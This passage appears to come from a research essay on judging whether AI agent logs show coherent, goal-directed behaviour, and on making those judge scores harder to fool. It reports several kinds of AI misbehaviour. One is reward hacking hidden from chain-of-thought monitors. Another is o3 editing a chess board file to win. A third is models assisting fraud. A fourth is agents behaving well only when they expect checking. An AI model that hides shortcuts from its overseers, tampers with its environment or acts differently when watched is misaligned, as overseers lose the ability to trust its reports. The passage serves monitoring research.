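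Training can make the problem worse if it rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning. Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Google looked at reward hacking, in which a model scores well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

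If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease in mentions. A story coder who compared logs from the start and end of the first run would have found fewer stated motives for cheating at the end, even though the model cheated more.

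Future logs may be even less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning a worse guide to behaviour: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but they call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

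### Seeing goals that aren't there

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a rectangle. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely as the movement of shapes. Nearly all the others wrote about people who chased, fought and hid from each other.

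An agent's log encourages this habit even more than the film did, because it begins with a goal and the agent explains its actions in the first person. A reader who knows the goal can usually think of some way a step might serve it, much as Riedl and Young's readers accepted almost any reason the story didn't rule out. Instructions can add to the bias. The OSWorld-Pro judge, for example, had to assign at least one subgoal to a step wherever possible.

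The same tendency can produce false reports of drift. The agent that fetched a useless key in the grid experiment may only have learned to associate keys with progress. A reader could easily take a few such moves as evidence of a hidden goal of collecting keys.

Researchers could estimate how much of a goal support score comes from the judge's tendency to see actions as serving whatever goal it is given by scoring the same log again with the wrong goal. They would replace the user's instruction with one from an unrelated task of the same general kind, and remove the agent's written references to its real goal because those would reveal the swap. If a run scored 0.9 with its real goal and 0.7 with the false one, most of the 0.9 would reflect that tendency.

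### Coherent runs with the wrong goal or false beliefs

Even an accurate score of 1 for goal support would show only that the agent's actions served the goal in the log, not that the goal was good or that the agent pursued it by acceptable means.

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. A goal hierarchy would place that edit directly under the user's instruction, as a subgoal of winning, and a causal network would show a short, unbroken path from the edit to the win.

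The person who wrote the instruction presumably wanted a game of chess, but a goal hierarchy starts from the instruction's wording. The scorer could add a rule against tampering with the board, as in the coding tests that checked for broken rules, but this would catch only violations someone had anticipated. Newer models may need such rules less often, since Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

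The instruction itself can also be harmful. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which leading models assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. An agent that carries out every step of a fraud for its user is as consistent as one that repairs a login.

The score also can't show why an agent serves the user's goal. An agent that keeps a shop profitable because it expects an examiner to check may take the same actions as one that would do so even if no one checked. Their behavior would differ only in situations the log doesn't contain.

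False beliefs are a separate problem. Yuan, Lin and colleagues point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that an agent's reasoning can be coherent and still rest on beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. The record of facts should catch many of these beliefs, but not those that came from a mistaken source. If the agent accepted a supplier's false claim without checking it, for example, the share of current facts would be 1 even if the whole plan depended on that claim.

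### Making the scores harder to fool

The most direct protection against misleading explanations is to delete the agent's reasoning and compaction summaries before scoring, leaving only the instruction, the actions and the tool results. The scorer then couldn't link two steps just because the agent wrote "therefore" between them.

The drawback is that some actions make sense only when the reader knows the reasons for them. In the shop run with the replaced goal, the agent searched for local events to find customers. Without the line that explains this, the search looks as aimless as the festival history. Some of the agent's own words would also remain in emails, notes and code comments.

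It therefore seems best to calculate goal support both with and without the agent's stated reasoning. If the two scores are close, the reasoning hardly matters. A large gap means that the evidence for the agent's consistency depends on what it said about itself, so those runs deserve a closer look.

Hiding later steps from the judge while it decides an action's purpose would reduce the bias that comes from seeing how the run ended. It should also help with the weakness that de Langis and colleagues found, since the traces of a contradiction were clearest at the sentence where it occurred. If the judge answers a question about each action, with the user's instruction repeated beside it, it doesn't have to remember at step 1,000 what looked wrong at step 400.

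Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If the judges all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. Yuan and colleagues similarly criticize methods that treat consensus as a sign of faithful reasoning. Judges built on the same model, or trained on each other's output, are likely to share blind spots such as the one about characters. At least one coder should be a person, even if that person reads only a small sample.

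Researchers could test an agent's stated reasons by replaying a run from the point where the agent explained a choice, removing the explanation, and checking whether it makes the same choice as often as before. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes a similar test of whether writing out particular steps changes the chance that the evidence supports an agent's final answer, compared with no written reasoning or an edited version. Removing a reason is probably a fairer test than contradicting it, because removal leaves the agent no planted error to correct.

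Checking every link in a long run this way would be impractical, but a random sample can put a limit on the error rate. If researchers checked 50 randomly chosen links and found all of them correct, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the links in the run were wrong. Each check would still take many replays, and the sample could easily miss the one link on which the whole score depends, such as the step where the shop agent turned to the festival's history. Researchers should therefore also always check the points where an agent seems to change direction.
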